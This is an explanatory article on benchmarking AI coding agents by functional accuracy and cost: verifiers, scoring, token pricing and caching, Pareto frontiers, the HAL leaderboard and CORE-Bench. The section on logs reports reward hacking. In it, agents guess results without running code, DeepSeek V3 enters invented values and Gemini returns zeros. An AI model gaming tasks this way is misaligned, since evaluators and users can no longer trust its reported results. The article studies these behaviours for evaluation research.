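# Benchmarking AI coding agents on end-to-end software tasks by functional accuracy and cost

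## How a coding agent's work is graded and priced

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, usually a terminal and a file editor, and sometimes a browser, so that it can carry out a software task by itself. To benchmark agents on end-to-end tasks, researchers give each agent a complete job, run the software it produces, and measure functional accuracy and cost. Functional accuracy is the share of tasks (or of required behaviours) on which the software works when it runs, and cost is the price of the attempt in dollars. Both depend on decisions that are easy to overlook on a leaderboard, such as how the checking works, what an almost-finished program scores, and which parts of the bill get a discount.

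Benchmark tasks have grown much larger since 2021. HumanEval, which OpenAI researchers released that year, asked a model to write a single function from a short description, and unit tests (small programs that call a piece of code and compare its output with the expected answer) checked the result. In SWE-bench, from 2023, the model receives a bug report from the code-hosting site GitHub and has to change a real, existing project to fix the bug. More recent benchmarks ask for whole applications. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) gives each model a short non-technical description and up to five hours to build a working web application from scratch. Larger tasks can separate models that smaller ones barely distinguish. Tran and colleagues report that MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 2.8 points apart on SWE-bench and 42.7 points apart on Vibe Code Bench.

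### From a written request to a result

A language model only produces text, so it needs a separate program, called a harness or, in some sources, a scaffold, to open files and run commands. The harness supplies the model's instructions and tools, executes the commands the model writes, manages the context (the text the model receives as input) and determines when to stop. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenHands. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) distinguishes this kind of harness from the evaluation harness, the software that prepares benchmark tasks, launches agents and checks outcomes.

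A benchmark scores a configuration, which is one model in one harness with fixed settings. The settings include reasoning effort, which controls how many tokens the model may use for thinking before it acts. A score reported for "Claude" or "GPT" without the harness and settings is therefore incomplete.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 GitHub issues that human reviewers screened for clear wording and reliable tests. In one of these issues, a user of matplotlib, a Python plotting library, reported that histograms in the "step" style did not fit their axes. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) use this task as the running example in *SWE-Proof*. They explain that matplotlib computed the bounds of the plot from a simplified set of points, which cut off parts of the plot.

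The evaluation harness starts a sealed environment that holds matplotlib at its base commit, the version of the code just before the real fix. The agent's harness sends the model the bug report and a list of tools. The model might reply with a command to search for the code that sets axis limits. The agent's harness runs the command, appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) calls each round a step, which consists of one call to the model and any tool calls the model makes in reply. The model reads more files, edits one, perhaps draws a test histogram, and eventually returns a final answer instead of another command. The lines it has added and removed make up its patch.

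The evaluation harness then grades the patch by running tests that the agent never saw, taken from the matplotlib developers' own fix. Some of these tests failed before that fix and passed after it. Others passed both before and after, and they check that the patch hasn't broken existing behavior. If all the tests pass, the task counts as resolved, even if the patch doesn't resemble the developers' version, known as the gold patch. Shayanfar and colleagues note that "resolved" means only that the benchmark accepts the run, and that the project's maintainers might still reject the patch.

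### What each kind of verifier can miss

The verifier is whatever decides whether the result works. For matplotlib it was a set of hidden unit tests, the most common choice because such tests are fast, cheap and repeatable. They are also incomplete. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes two weaknesses in the tests that SWE-bench takes from developers. Coverage gaps are places where no test runs the code that the patch affects. Semantic blind spots are places where a test runs that code but accepts behaviour that is only superficially right. When the SWE-ABS researchers strengthened the tests, 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed now failed, about one in five. Ma and colleagues got a similar figure with a different method. They wrote a formal specification for each of the 500 tasks, a mathematical statement of what the new code must do, and looked for inputs on which a patch violated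 it. They found such an input for around a quarter of the Claude Opus 4.8 patches that passed every hidden test.

Tests can also reject good work. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that when the SWE-ABS researchers inspected the tests they had added, they found 53 tasks out of 500 where the new tests required behaviour specific to the gold patch, so a different but valid fix could have failed. The researchers revised or removed those tests before their main evaluation, but the one-in-five figure still depends on the revised tests being fair.

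A scripted end-to-end test starts the finished program and operates it from outside, as a user would. For a web application, the script typically controls a browser through a tool such as Playwright. This catches failures that unit tests often miss, where each part works but the parts do not work together. However, a script that locates a button by a fixed identifier will fail a working application that uses a different one. Tran and colleagues rejected scripted tests for this reason.

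Programs without a graphical interface are easier to test from outside. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has agents rebuild 480 open-source projects from deliberately vague requests. It runs each finished program on a fixed set of inputs and compares the outputs with those of the original project, so the agent can structure the code however it likes. Peng and colleagues concede that this test cannot tell a maintainable program from one with narrowly hard-coded answers.

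Tran and colleagues instead used a second AI agent that opens the application in a browser and follows written instructions, such as creating an account, publishing a post and commenting on it. The agent finds buttons by looking at the page, so it needs no fixed identifiers. The drawback is that the results depend on how well the model judges the application. Tran and colleagues had people repeat the checks by hand on 18 applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the human reviewers on 86.4% of the individual checks and GPT-5.2 on 36.1%, while pairs of humans agreed on 89% to 94%. Scores from a judge with such low agreement would have meant very little. Even a good judge sees only the screen, so insecure or unreadable code can pass.

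The last common verifier is a rubric, a list of written criteria that a model applies while reading the code or the record of the run. A rubric can cover qualities that tests miss, such as whether the code has a sensible structure. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists the drawbacks: the verdict can change from one reading to the next, it costs more than running a test, and it needs calibration against human graders. More seriously, reading code is a poor substitute for running it, so rubrics are more useful alongside an execution test than in place of one. Peng and colleagues also had a model compare each generated project with the original source. Of six models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the highest mark for similarity of behaviour and abstractions, but it came fifth when the programs were run.

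### From checks to a score

A verifier usually runs many checks on one task. All-or-nothing scoring counts the task only if every check passes, while partial credit gives it the share of checks that pass. The two methods can produce very different results. In ICAE-Bench, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2% of all test cases, but no model got more than 13 of the 480 projects (under 3%) completely right. The share of test cases passed indicates how much of the requested behaviour exists. The share of projects completed is closer to what a customer would want to know, but a program that fails on one edge case gets the same score as one that passes no checks.

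Many benchmarks combine all-or-nothing grading with partial credit. Tran and colleagues divide each application into workflows, pass a workflow if at least 90% of its steps succeed, and report the share of workflows that pass. FrontierCode-AA 2.0, one of the tests behind Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, divides its checks into blocking and non-blocking ones. An attempt that fails any blocking check scores zero, so passing easy checks can't make up for broken core functionality. An attempt that passes all the blocking checks scores between 70% and 100%, depending on the non-blocking ones.

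Agents also behave differently from one run to the next. The usual headline figure is pass@1, the share of tasks solved in a single attempt, and careful evaluators average it over several separate runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each configuration ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With nothing changed between runs, a configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), their power analysis implies that detecting a 2-point gain in pass@1 takes about 9 runs, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

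Two related figures describe what repeated attempts would bring. Suppose an agent tries a task m times and succeeds c times, and write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. For k attempts drawn at random from the m:

- pass@k, the chance that at least one succeeds, is 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k);
- pass^k, the chance that all of them succeed, is C(c, k) / C(m, k).

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, are both averaged over all tasks and are equal when k = 1. For one configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the open model DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. A high pass@5 helps a user only if there is a way to identify the successful attempt, and the user pays for all five attempts.

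### What a run costs

Model providers charge by the token, the unit of text that models read and write. Output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens, yet in agent work the input usually dominates the bill. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness sends the whole conversation again at every step. If each step adds k tokens, the first request contains k tokens, the second 2k and the last nk. Over n steps the model reads

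k + 2k + … + nk = k · n(n + 1) / 2

input tokens. Twice as many steps means roughly four times as much input.

Prompt caching reduces this cost because the provider keeps the processed form of the conversation so far and charges much less to read it again. The following example assumes a run of 50 steps that each add 2,000 tokens, with 30,000 output tokens in total. It uses invented round prices of $3 per million input tokens, $0.30 per million cached input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

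| | Tokens | With caching | Without caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 100,000 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Input sent again | 2,450,000 | $0.74 | $7.35 |
| Output | 30,000 | $0.45 | $0.45 |
| Total | | $1.49 | $8.10 |

The agent's conversation is 100,000 tokens long at the end, but the model has read 2.55 million tokens in total. Even at a tenth of the price, re-reading accounts for half the cost of the run with caching. These numbers are close to those from the real sessions that Zhu and colleagues logged, where a typical step added 1,700 to 1,800 tokens and caches served 95.7% of the input, compared with 96% here. If the same agent needed 100 steps and its output also doubled, the run would cost $4.47 with caching and $31.20 without.

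*expensively quadratic*, a blog post from exe.dev, a company with its own coding agent, shows the same pattern in an ordinary conversation about adding a feature. The conversation cost $12.93, and cache reads made up half of the cost by the time it reached 27,500 tokens and 87% by the end. The post usefully corrects the word "quadratic" by explaining that the cost depends on the length of the conversation times the number of calls, so reading a file in one call costs less than reading it in five.

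Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, put the whole bill into one line:

cost = U + cC + pO

U, C and O are the numbers of uncached input, cached input and output tokens in the run. A cached input token costs c times as much as an uncached one, and an output token costs p times as much as an uncached input token. In the example, c is 0.1 and p is 5, so the run costs as much as 495,000 uncached input tokens, or $1.49.

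Real price lists differ most in c, which can matter more than the headline price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens, $40 for output and $0.20 for cache reads. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $10, $50 and $1 at its short-context rates. If both models took the 50 steps above, the run would cost $2.49 on Fable and $4.95 on Astra. Fable's input and output prices are only a fifth lower, so most of the gap comes from its cheaper cache reads. Both companies charge 1.25 times the base input price for cache writes (Anthropic's rate is for five-minute writes), which adds 20 to 25 cents to each run.

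The formula for n steps assumes that the conversation only grows. Sometimes it shrinks, because a harness that nears the model's limit replaces the history with a summary, a step known as compaction. Zhu and colleagues saw this in 9.7% of sessions. It is tempting to save money by deleting old material much earlier, but a cache matches only an unchanged beginning. After a deletion, everything that follows the gap goes through once more at the full price. Yang and colleagues work out when this pays. Deleting B tokens saves cB on each of the R requests that remain, and costs an extra (1 − c)S once, where S is the number of tokens after the gap. So deletion pays only if

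R · c · B > (1 − c) · S.

If an agent deletes 1,000 tokens that have 5,000 tokens after them, and c is 0.1, the deletion has a one-off cost equivalent to 4,500 uncached tokens and saves the equivalent of 100 on each later request. The agent would need more than 45 further steps to save money overall.

In their experiments, hiding all but the ten latest tool outputs cut costs by 19% and 25% for two models when cached input had no discount. When cached input was priced at a tenth of the uncached rate, the same change raised costs by 116% and 87%. When Yang and colleagues gave agents a package of relevant code at the start, the agents searched less, but the runs cost 33% to 42% more and the agents solved no measurably larger share of tasks. A harness designer therefore cannot judge such changes from token counts alone.

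### Cost per task, cost per success and the Pareto frontier

Cost per task is the average price of one attempt, whether or not it succeeds. An average is needed because the cost of a single run varies so much. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each task of SWE-bench Verified. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task. The models generally used more tokens on tasks that all of them failed than on tasks that all of them solved, apparently because they had no reliable way to recognise a task they couldn't solve and stop.

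Cost per success is total spending, including spending on failed attempts, divided by the number of tasks solved. With one attempt per task, this equals cost per task divided by the success rate. Three hypothetical agents, each with one attempt at the same 100 tasks, show how the measures can disagree.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | $0.50 | $1.25 |
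| B | 60 | $1.50 | $2.50 |
| C | 55 | $2.00 | $3.64 |

Agent C is a poor choice on these figures, since B solves more tasks for less money. Neither A nor B is the clear winner, because A is cheaper and B is more accurate. The 20 additional tasks that B solves cost an additional $100, or $5 each. A and B, but not C, form the Pareto frontier, which is the set of configurations that no other configuration beats on accuracy or cost without doing worse on the other. Sending each task to A or B at random gives results between the two.

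The results that Tran and colleagues published in March 2026 show the same pattern, for models that newer ones have since replaced. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 61.8% of workflows at $11.91 per application and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 57.6% at $8.69, so neither is better on both accuracy and cost. GPT-5.2 was less accurate and more expensive than both, passing 53.5% at $17.75. The accuracy figures have standard errors of four to five points, so the order of the three on accuracy is uncertain. It is much harder to attribute to chance that GPT-5.2 cost twice as much as Opus.

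## What changed when Princeton researchers reported cost

In early 2024, developers usually ranked coding agents by accuracy alone, often on HumanEval, and the papers behind the top entries did not report cost as a main result. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reran three of those agents for *AI Agents That Matter* and recorded what each cost to run. The same group at Princeton University then built a public leaderboard that lists a cost beside every score.

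### Three published agents and three simple baselines

Each of HumanEval's 164 problems includes a few example tests in its description, and a separate set of tests determines whether the finished function is correct. An agent can run the example tests, so it can often detect a wrong answer before submitting it.

The three published agents all rely on this. When a program fails an example test, LDB steps through the program as it runs and looks for the fault. Reflexion has the model write down why its answer failed and then try again. LATS explores several versions of the program as branches of a tree. Kapoor and colleagues compared these agents with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on their own, and with three baselines that take almost no design work:

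- **Retry** gives the same model the same problem up to five times and stops when an answer passes the example tests. The temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, stays at zero. Output still varies slightly at zero, so a later attempt can succeed where the first one failed.
- **Warming** does the same but raises the temperature to 0.3 for the second and third attempts and to 0.5 for the last two, which makes the later answers more varied.
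- **Escalation** starts with a small, cheap model, Llama-3 8B. If the answer fails, the problem goes to GPT-3.5, then to Llama-3 70B and finally to GPT-4.

The Princeton researchers ran each agent five times on all 164 problems. The table shows each agent's average accuracy and the average cost of running it on the whole set at April 2024 prices.

| Agent | Accuracy | Cost of 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
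| GPT-3.5 alone | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| LDB with GPT-3.5 | 80.2% | $0.63 |
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LDB with GPT-4, debugging with GPT-3.5 | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry with GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and was five percentage points less accurate. Its best run scored 91.5%, below warming's worst run at 92.1%. GPT-4 without an agent was also slightly more accurate than LATS and Reflexion. LDB with GPT-4 matched warming's accuracy but cost 2.6 times as much. The version of LDB that used GPT-3.5 for debugging was slightly cheaper than warming but two points less accurate.

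Warming costs only 27% more than a single call to GPT-4 because most answers pass the example tests the first time, and only the failures need another attempt. Escalation is cheap for the same reason. It is less accurate than GPT-4 alone because the agent stops once an answer passes the example tests, and a weak model's answer sometimes passes those but fails the final tests.

Kapoor and colleagues repeated the experiment with the June 2023 model versions because newer versions of GPT-4 might have seen HumanEval's solutions in training. The complex agents again did no better than the simple baselines. Running LATS with GPT-4, which was then a more expensive model, cost $360.

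### Why accuracy alone cannot show progress

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a test reliably identifies a correct answer, the chance of success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.3 and five attempts, that is 83%. A developer can therefore climb an accuracy ranking without a new technique by paying for more attempts. Kapoor and colleagues cite the extreme case of DeepMind's AlphaCode, which solved almost none of its competition problems without retries, over 15% with 1,000 retries, and over 30% with a million.

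Reflection, debugging and tree search all make extra calls to the model, so if an agent that uses them beats a single call, the gain could come from the agent's design or from the extra attempts. Researchers can tell the two apart only by comparing the agent with a baseline that has a similar budget. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared an agent design with retry, warming or escalation on HumanEval. They conclude that evaluators must control for cost even if they care only about finding better designs.

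The argument is strongest where a good test is available, because retrying is only as good as the test, as the escalation result shows. Each HumanEval problem comes with a good test, whereas a bug report often has no failing test. HumanEval problems are also short, so planning or debugging might still help on longer tasks. Kapoor and colleagues accept this and say such methods could prove useful on SWE-bench. Their experiment removed the evidence for complex designs on HumanEval but left open whether they help on other tasks.

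They also found errors in the published scores. Reflexion had reported 91%, while the five new runs ranged from 86.0% to 90.9%. The LATS code marked some wrong answers as correct, and its developers had left out one problem.

### Why the frontier is a convex hull

By the usual definition, GPT-4 on its own would be on the Pareto frontier, because no agent in the table is both cheaper and more accurate. Kapoor and colleagues leave it out because a buyer can combine two agents by choosing between them at random.

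Take escalation at $0.27 and warming at $2.45. A buyer who sends each problem to warming with probability 0.76, and otherwise to escalation, pays about $1.93 on average, the same as for GPT-4 alone. The expected accuracy is

0.76 × 93.2% + 0.24 × 85.0% ≈ 91.2%,

which is better than GPT-4's 89.6%. As the probability changes, the combination moves along the straight line between the two agents, so any agent below that line is a worse purchase than some mixture. The frontier that remains is the upper edge of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points.

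This reasoning holds for averages over many tasks, since each task still goes to one agent or the other. A buyer who can tell which problems are hard should be able to do better than the line by choosing agents on that basis instead of at random.

### Evaluation for science and evaluation for purchase

Kapoor and colleagues think dollars are the wrong measure of cost for researchers testing whether a new architecture or training set produces better models. Prices fall, so a score in dollars would not stay fixed, and a large company may charge less because of its size. These researchers can instead hold the amount of computing power constant.

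A developer choosing a model for a product needs to measure price, and the result should change when prices do. Technical stand-ins for price can mislead. Mistral promoted one of its models with a chart of accuracy against active parameters, the parameters a model uses to process each token. On that chart, Mixtral 8x7B appeared to cost about the same as Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 the provider Anyscale charged twice as much for Mixtral.

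How a benchmark groups its questions can also distort cost. In NovelQA, a model receives a whole novel and every question about it at once. Under that setup, a system that retrieves only the relevant passages costs half as much as one that reads the full book. Real users ask one question at a time, so the second system must process the book again for each question. Kapoor and colleagues found that retrieval then cost over 20 times less at roughly equal accuracy. Prompt caching would narrow the gap for questions asked in quick succession. A coding benchmark made of separate tasks has a similar problem, because a developer who asks for several changes to one project may pay to load it only once.

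Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish input and output token counts alongside the dollar cost, so readers can recalculate the cost at current prices. When caching is used, readers also need the number of cached input tokens.

Buyers can sometimes spend money once to save on every later task. In a separate experiment on question answering, Kapoor and colleagues used an automatic search to find prompts with fewer worked examples. The cost per question fell by 53% for GPT-3.5 and 41% for Llama-3 70B, with similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 questions, so the search would not have been worthwhile for an agent that will run only a few dozen times.

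### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) extended cost reporting to longer and more varied tasks. The paper came out in October 2025 and was published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. The leaderboard (HAL) is based on 21,730 runs with 9 models on 9 benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 a run.

Two of the nine benchmarks consist of ordinary programming tasks. SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50 tasks chosen at random from the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, and USACO has 307 competition problems. Three others involve scientific code, and the remaining four cover web tasks and airline customer service. Only two of the nine already had published results for at least four of the models in the same harness. HAL supplied common harnesses and logged every call to a model. It also spread the runs over hundreds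 of cloud machines, which cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours.

Spending more rarely put a model on the frontier. Kapoor and colleagues report that the most costly model run was on the frontier in only 1 of the 9 benchmarks, and that on average less than a third of the models were on the frontier of a given benchmark. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier with the highest score, 51.1%, at a cost of $412. With more reasoning, the same model cost $510 and scored 42.2%. The harness could matter as much as the model's price. On a set of web tasks, GPT-5 in one harness scored 42.3% for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in another scored 40.0% for $1,577.

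HAL's frontier is a convex hull with an extra point at zero accuracy and zero cost, since a buyer can always decline to run an agent. This removes some very cheap entries from the frontier. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 2.6% for $2.18 and o4-mini at low effort scored 28.1% for $9.22. A buyer with $2.18 could run o4-mini on 24% of the tasks, skip the rest and expect to score 6.6%.

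With the extra point included, the agent with the lowest cost per success is always on the frontier, because the line from zero to that agent is the steepest. This helps explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose tokens cost less than a hundredth of the price of Claude Opus 4.1's, was on it in 7 of the 9 benchmarks. A company that needs every bug fixed can't treat skipped tasks as free, so a place on this frontier is weak evidence that an agent is worth using there.

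#### Reasoning effort

Kapoor and colleagues also ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort. The full tables in the first version of *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) show that the higher level reduced accuracy in 17 of 36 comparisons, increased it in 15 and made no difference in 4. The abstract therefore slightly overstates the result when it says that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs.

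In the two best-documented cases, both on CORE-Bench Hard with the same harness, more reasoning raised o4-mini from 8 solved tasks out of 45 to 12 but lowered Claude Opus 4.1 from 23 to 19. Most configurations ran only once, so a difference of four tasks could easily be chance. The settings were also modest and are hard to compare, because "high" gave the Claude models 4,096 tokens for thinking and OpenAI does not disclose what its levels allow. The experiment is good evidence that a buyer in 2025 could not count on a higher setting to improve results. It provides little evidence that reasoning does harm, and little information about models that can think for much longer.

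#### Tokens and dollars

The group drew each frontier twice, once in dollars and once in tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in 3 of the 8 benchmarks it attempted and on the dollar frontier in 1. It often used its tokens well, but each token was expensive. (Kapoor and colleagues skipped the ninth benchmark because they estimated that Opus would cost about $20,000 there.)

A frontier measured in dollars can also change when prices do, even if the agents stay the same. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release. A frontier measured in tokens isn't affected by price cuts, so it is more useful to a researcher. But it counts a cheap cached token the same as an expensive output token, so neither version replaces the other. HAL's web pages let readers enter their own token prices and see how the costs change.

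### Costly failures on SWE-bench Verified Mini

HAL tested most models on SWE-bench Verified Mini in both SWE-Agent, a harness built for code editing, and a general-purpose harness that the Princeton group wrote. These are some results from the first version of the paper. The last two columns are calculated from the total cost and the 50 tasks.

| Model and harness | Solved | Total cost | Cost per task | Cost per success |
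|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, SWE-Agent | 12 | $4.72 | $0.09 | $0.39 |
| GPT-5 Medium, SWE-Agent | 23 | $162.93 | $3.26 | $7.08 |
| o4-mini Low, SWE-Agent | 27 | $259.20 | $5.18 | $9.60 |
| o3 Medium, SWE-Agent | 23 | $483.43 | $9.67 | $21.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-Agent | 27 | $1,789.67 | $35.79 | $66.28 |
| DeepSeek R1, general harness | 3 | $146.71 | $2.93 | $48.90 |
| o3 Medium, general harness | 0 | $585.71 | $11.71 | none |

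In the general harness, o3 spent $585.71 and fixed nothing. It solved 23 of the same tasks in SWE-Agent for about $100 less, so the zero probably reflects a poor fit between the model and the harness, or a fault in the setup. An accuracy ranking would put this run level with DeepSeek R1 in SWE-Agent, which also solved nothing but spent only $4.16. In the general harness, DeepSeek R1 cost less per attempt than GPT-5, at $2.93, but seven times as much per fix.

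SWE-Agent was more accurate than the general harness in 11 of 12 comparisons on this benchmark. A developer who looked only at cost per task would often have picked the general harness and gotten far fewer fixes.

HAL's dollar figures for SWE-Agent may be too high because SWE-Agent uses prompt caching, but HAL counted every input token at full price. Caching can cut the bill for a long run by more than 80%, so the Opus run may have cost far less than $1,790. The error could also change the cost rankings of harnesses, and of models whose providers give different discounts.

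A single run is an unreliable measure of cost as well as accuracy. On the leaderboard's later *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page, one run of Claude Opus 4.1 in SWE-Agent solved 54% of the tasks for $1,790, and another solved 68% for $913. Two Claude Haiku 4.5 runs that shared a configuration both scored 24%, but one cost $87 and the other $209.

That page also shows how fast a frontier goes out of date. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash remained of the three configurations on the original frontier after the group added the Claude 4.5 models. GPT-5 in SWE-Agent (46% for $163) dropped off, even though no single entry was both cheaper and more accurate, because a random mixture of two others would have reached about 51% for the same cost. Those two were Claude Haiku 4.5 in the general harness (44% for $65) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-Agent (72% for $464).

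### What the logs showed

Agents can pass a task without doing the work it is meant to test, which researchers call reward hacking. To look for this, Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a tool that uses a language model to read the record of each run and flag behaviour that matches a written description. They checked samples of the flagged runs by hand and agreed with at least 87% of the flags. They did not measure how much Docent missed.

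On AssistantBench, the researchers found eight cases in which an agent came across the answer online, in a copy of the benchmark on the website Hugging Face or in a research paper. Some of those agents noticed this and kept searching for the answer themselves. On CORE-Bench, where the agent must run a paper's code and report the results, some agents guessed from general knowledge or searched the code for the answer without running it. When a script produced errors, DeepSeek V3 typed invented values into it. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, Gemini 2.0 Flash had to calculate a grid of physical quantities and wrote a function that returned only zeros.

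Shortcuts like these can make an agent look more accurate than one that does the task, and also cheaper, because a guess uses fewer tokens than a real attempt. The group did not run this analysis on SWE-bench Verified Mini, so the costs and scores in the table above have not been checked for shortcuts.

Docent's analysis of the logs also showed that the official harness for the airline benchmark gave models some worked examples from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with that harness, and they threw the results out. In three other benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle in the harness or environment, such as a missing file or a crashed browser, in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed.

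### How CORE-Bench came to be solved

In December 2025, the researcher Nicholas Carlini sent the Princeton group a new result on CORE-Bench Hard. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the group's own harness for the benchmark, but scored 78% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The leaderboard's *Claude Code* page lists the cost as $87.16, a fifth of what Claude Opus 4.1 had cost in CORE-Agent, where it scored 51%.

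The group then checked the remaining failures by hand and found that many were grading errors. When they built the benchmark, they had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the three results. If all three were identical, the range was a single value, so a tiny rounding difference counted as a mistake. Other questions had more than one valid reading. One task had become impossible because its dataset was no longer online. The corrections raised the score to 95%, and the group declared the benchmark solved. Most of these errors had gone unnoticed when the benchmark was new because the best agents scored only about 20%.

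The harness affected models differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44% to 62% in Claude Code, but Claude Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points worse there than in CORE-Agent. This undermined an assumption behind HAL, that running every model in the same harness gives a fair comparison. Kapoor suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and held back stronger ones. In either case, a model's cost and accuracy in a shared harness may be a poor guide to what it can do in its developer's own harness.

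Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later reviewed the whole benchmark in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. They found errors in 15 tasks, and 20 tasks that agents could solve by a shortcut, such as reading a result already stored in the files. They repaired or removed these and added new tasks, leaving 39 in total. On the new version, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89.7% in Claude Code and 82.1% in CORE-Agent, a gap of about 8 points, compared with 36 before. The tasks and some settings had changed, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable, but faulty tasks may have accounted for part of the original gap.

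In the newer results, which harness did better also depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in CORE-Agent and 36 in Claude Code, while GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex and 51.3% in CORE-Agent. A possible reason, based on the logs, is that GPT-5.4 took its answer from an image of a chart in 56% of CORE-Agent runs, compared with 1% of Codex runs, where it usually got the number from the program's output. Reading a chart worked well after the code had run properly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on the code.

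Several configurations were now close to a perfect score but still differed in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high effort both solved 97.4% of the tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost roughly 60% less. Nadgir and colleagues again found that comparing configurations by tokens gave different results from comparing them by dollars, partly because some configurations used caching heavily and CORE-Agent used none.

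### From cost to reliability

The Princeton group has since stopped adding new models to HAL and turned to measuring reliability. The newest model on the SWE-bench Verified Mini page dates from October 2025, so the page is no longer a guide to current models.

In the new work, the variation in cost between runs counts as a fault in its own right. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define twelve measures, and four of them compare repeated runs of the same task. Two of the four check whether the agent takes similar steps each time, and the others cover outcomes and resources. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. For resources such as money and time, they divide the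 standard deviation across runs by the mean, average that ratio over the resources and take

C = exp(−average ratio).

C is 1 if every run costs the same, and 0.61 if the standard deviation is half the mean. Neither measure accounts for accuracy, so both only make sense alongside a success rate. An agent that always fails at a fixed price would get the top score on both. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

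They also measure whether an agent's stated confidence predicts success, which matters to anyone deciding when to escalate to a more expensive model on tasks without tests. Nadgir and colleagues ran five OpenAI models in Codex on the repaired CORE-Bench and asked for a confidence rating at the end of each run. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but gave an average confidence of 32%. No agent's ratings distinguished its successes from its failures better than chance, so a developer who escalated based on them would have paid for the more expensive model on more or less random tasks.

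## SWE-bench and the comparison of models with nearly equal scores

The best agents nearly completed both CORE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues on which top scores came within a few points of 100% during 2026. The top models have almost equal accuracy on SWE-bench Verified but very different prices. Choosing the cheapest is safe only if the models also perform similarly on other work and the small gaps between their scores are meaningful.

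### How a merged fix becomes a task

Carlos Jimenez and colleagues built the original benchmark, described in *SWE-bench* (2023), from GitHub pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a project's maintainers merge if they accept it. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular open-source Python projects and kept those that met three conditions, listed in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026): the maintainers had merged the request, it resolved a reported issue, and it changed at least one test file.

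SWE-bench added the developers' new tests from each pull request to the project and ran them twice, first without the rest of the pull request and then with it. A pull request became a task only if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second, which left 2,294 tasks.

The tests whose results changed are called fail-to-pass tests, and those that must keep passing, as in the matplotlib example, are called pass-to-pass tests. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a SWE-bench task has an average of 121 tests, of which 9 are fail-to-pass, and that the developers' fix averages 33 lines.

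This method takes little work because the developers have already written both the solution and the tests. But they wrote the tests to check their own fix, and the fix is public. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company tried to deal with unfair tests in 2024 by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks. It kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

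### From 65% to 97%

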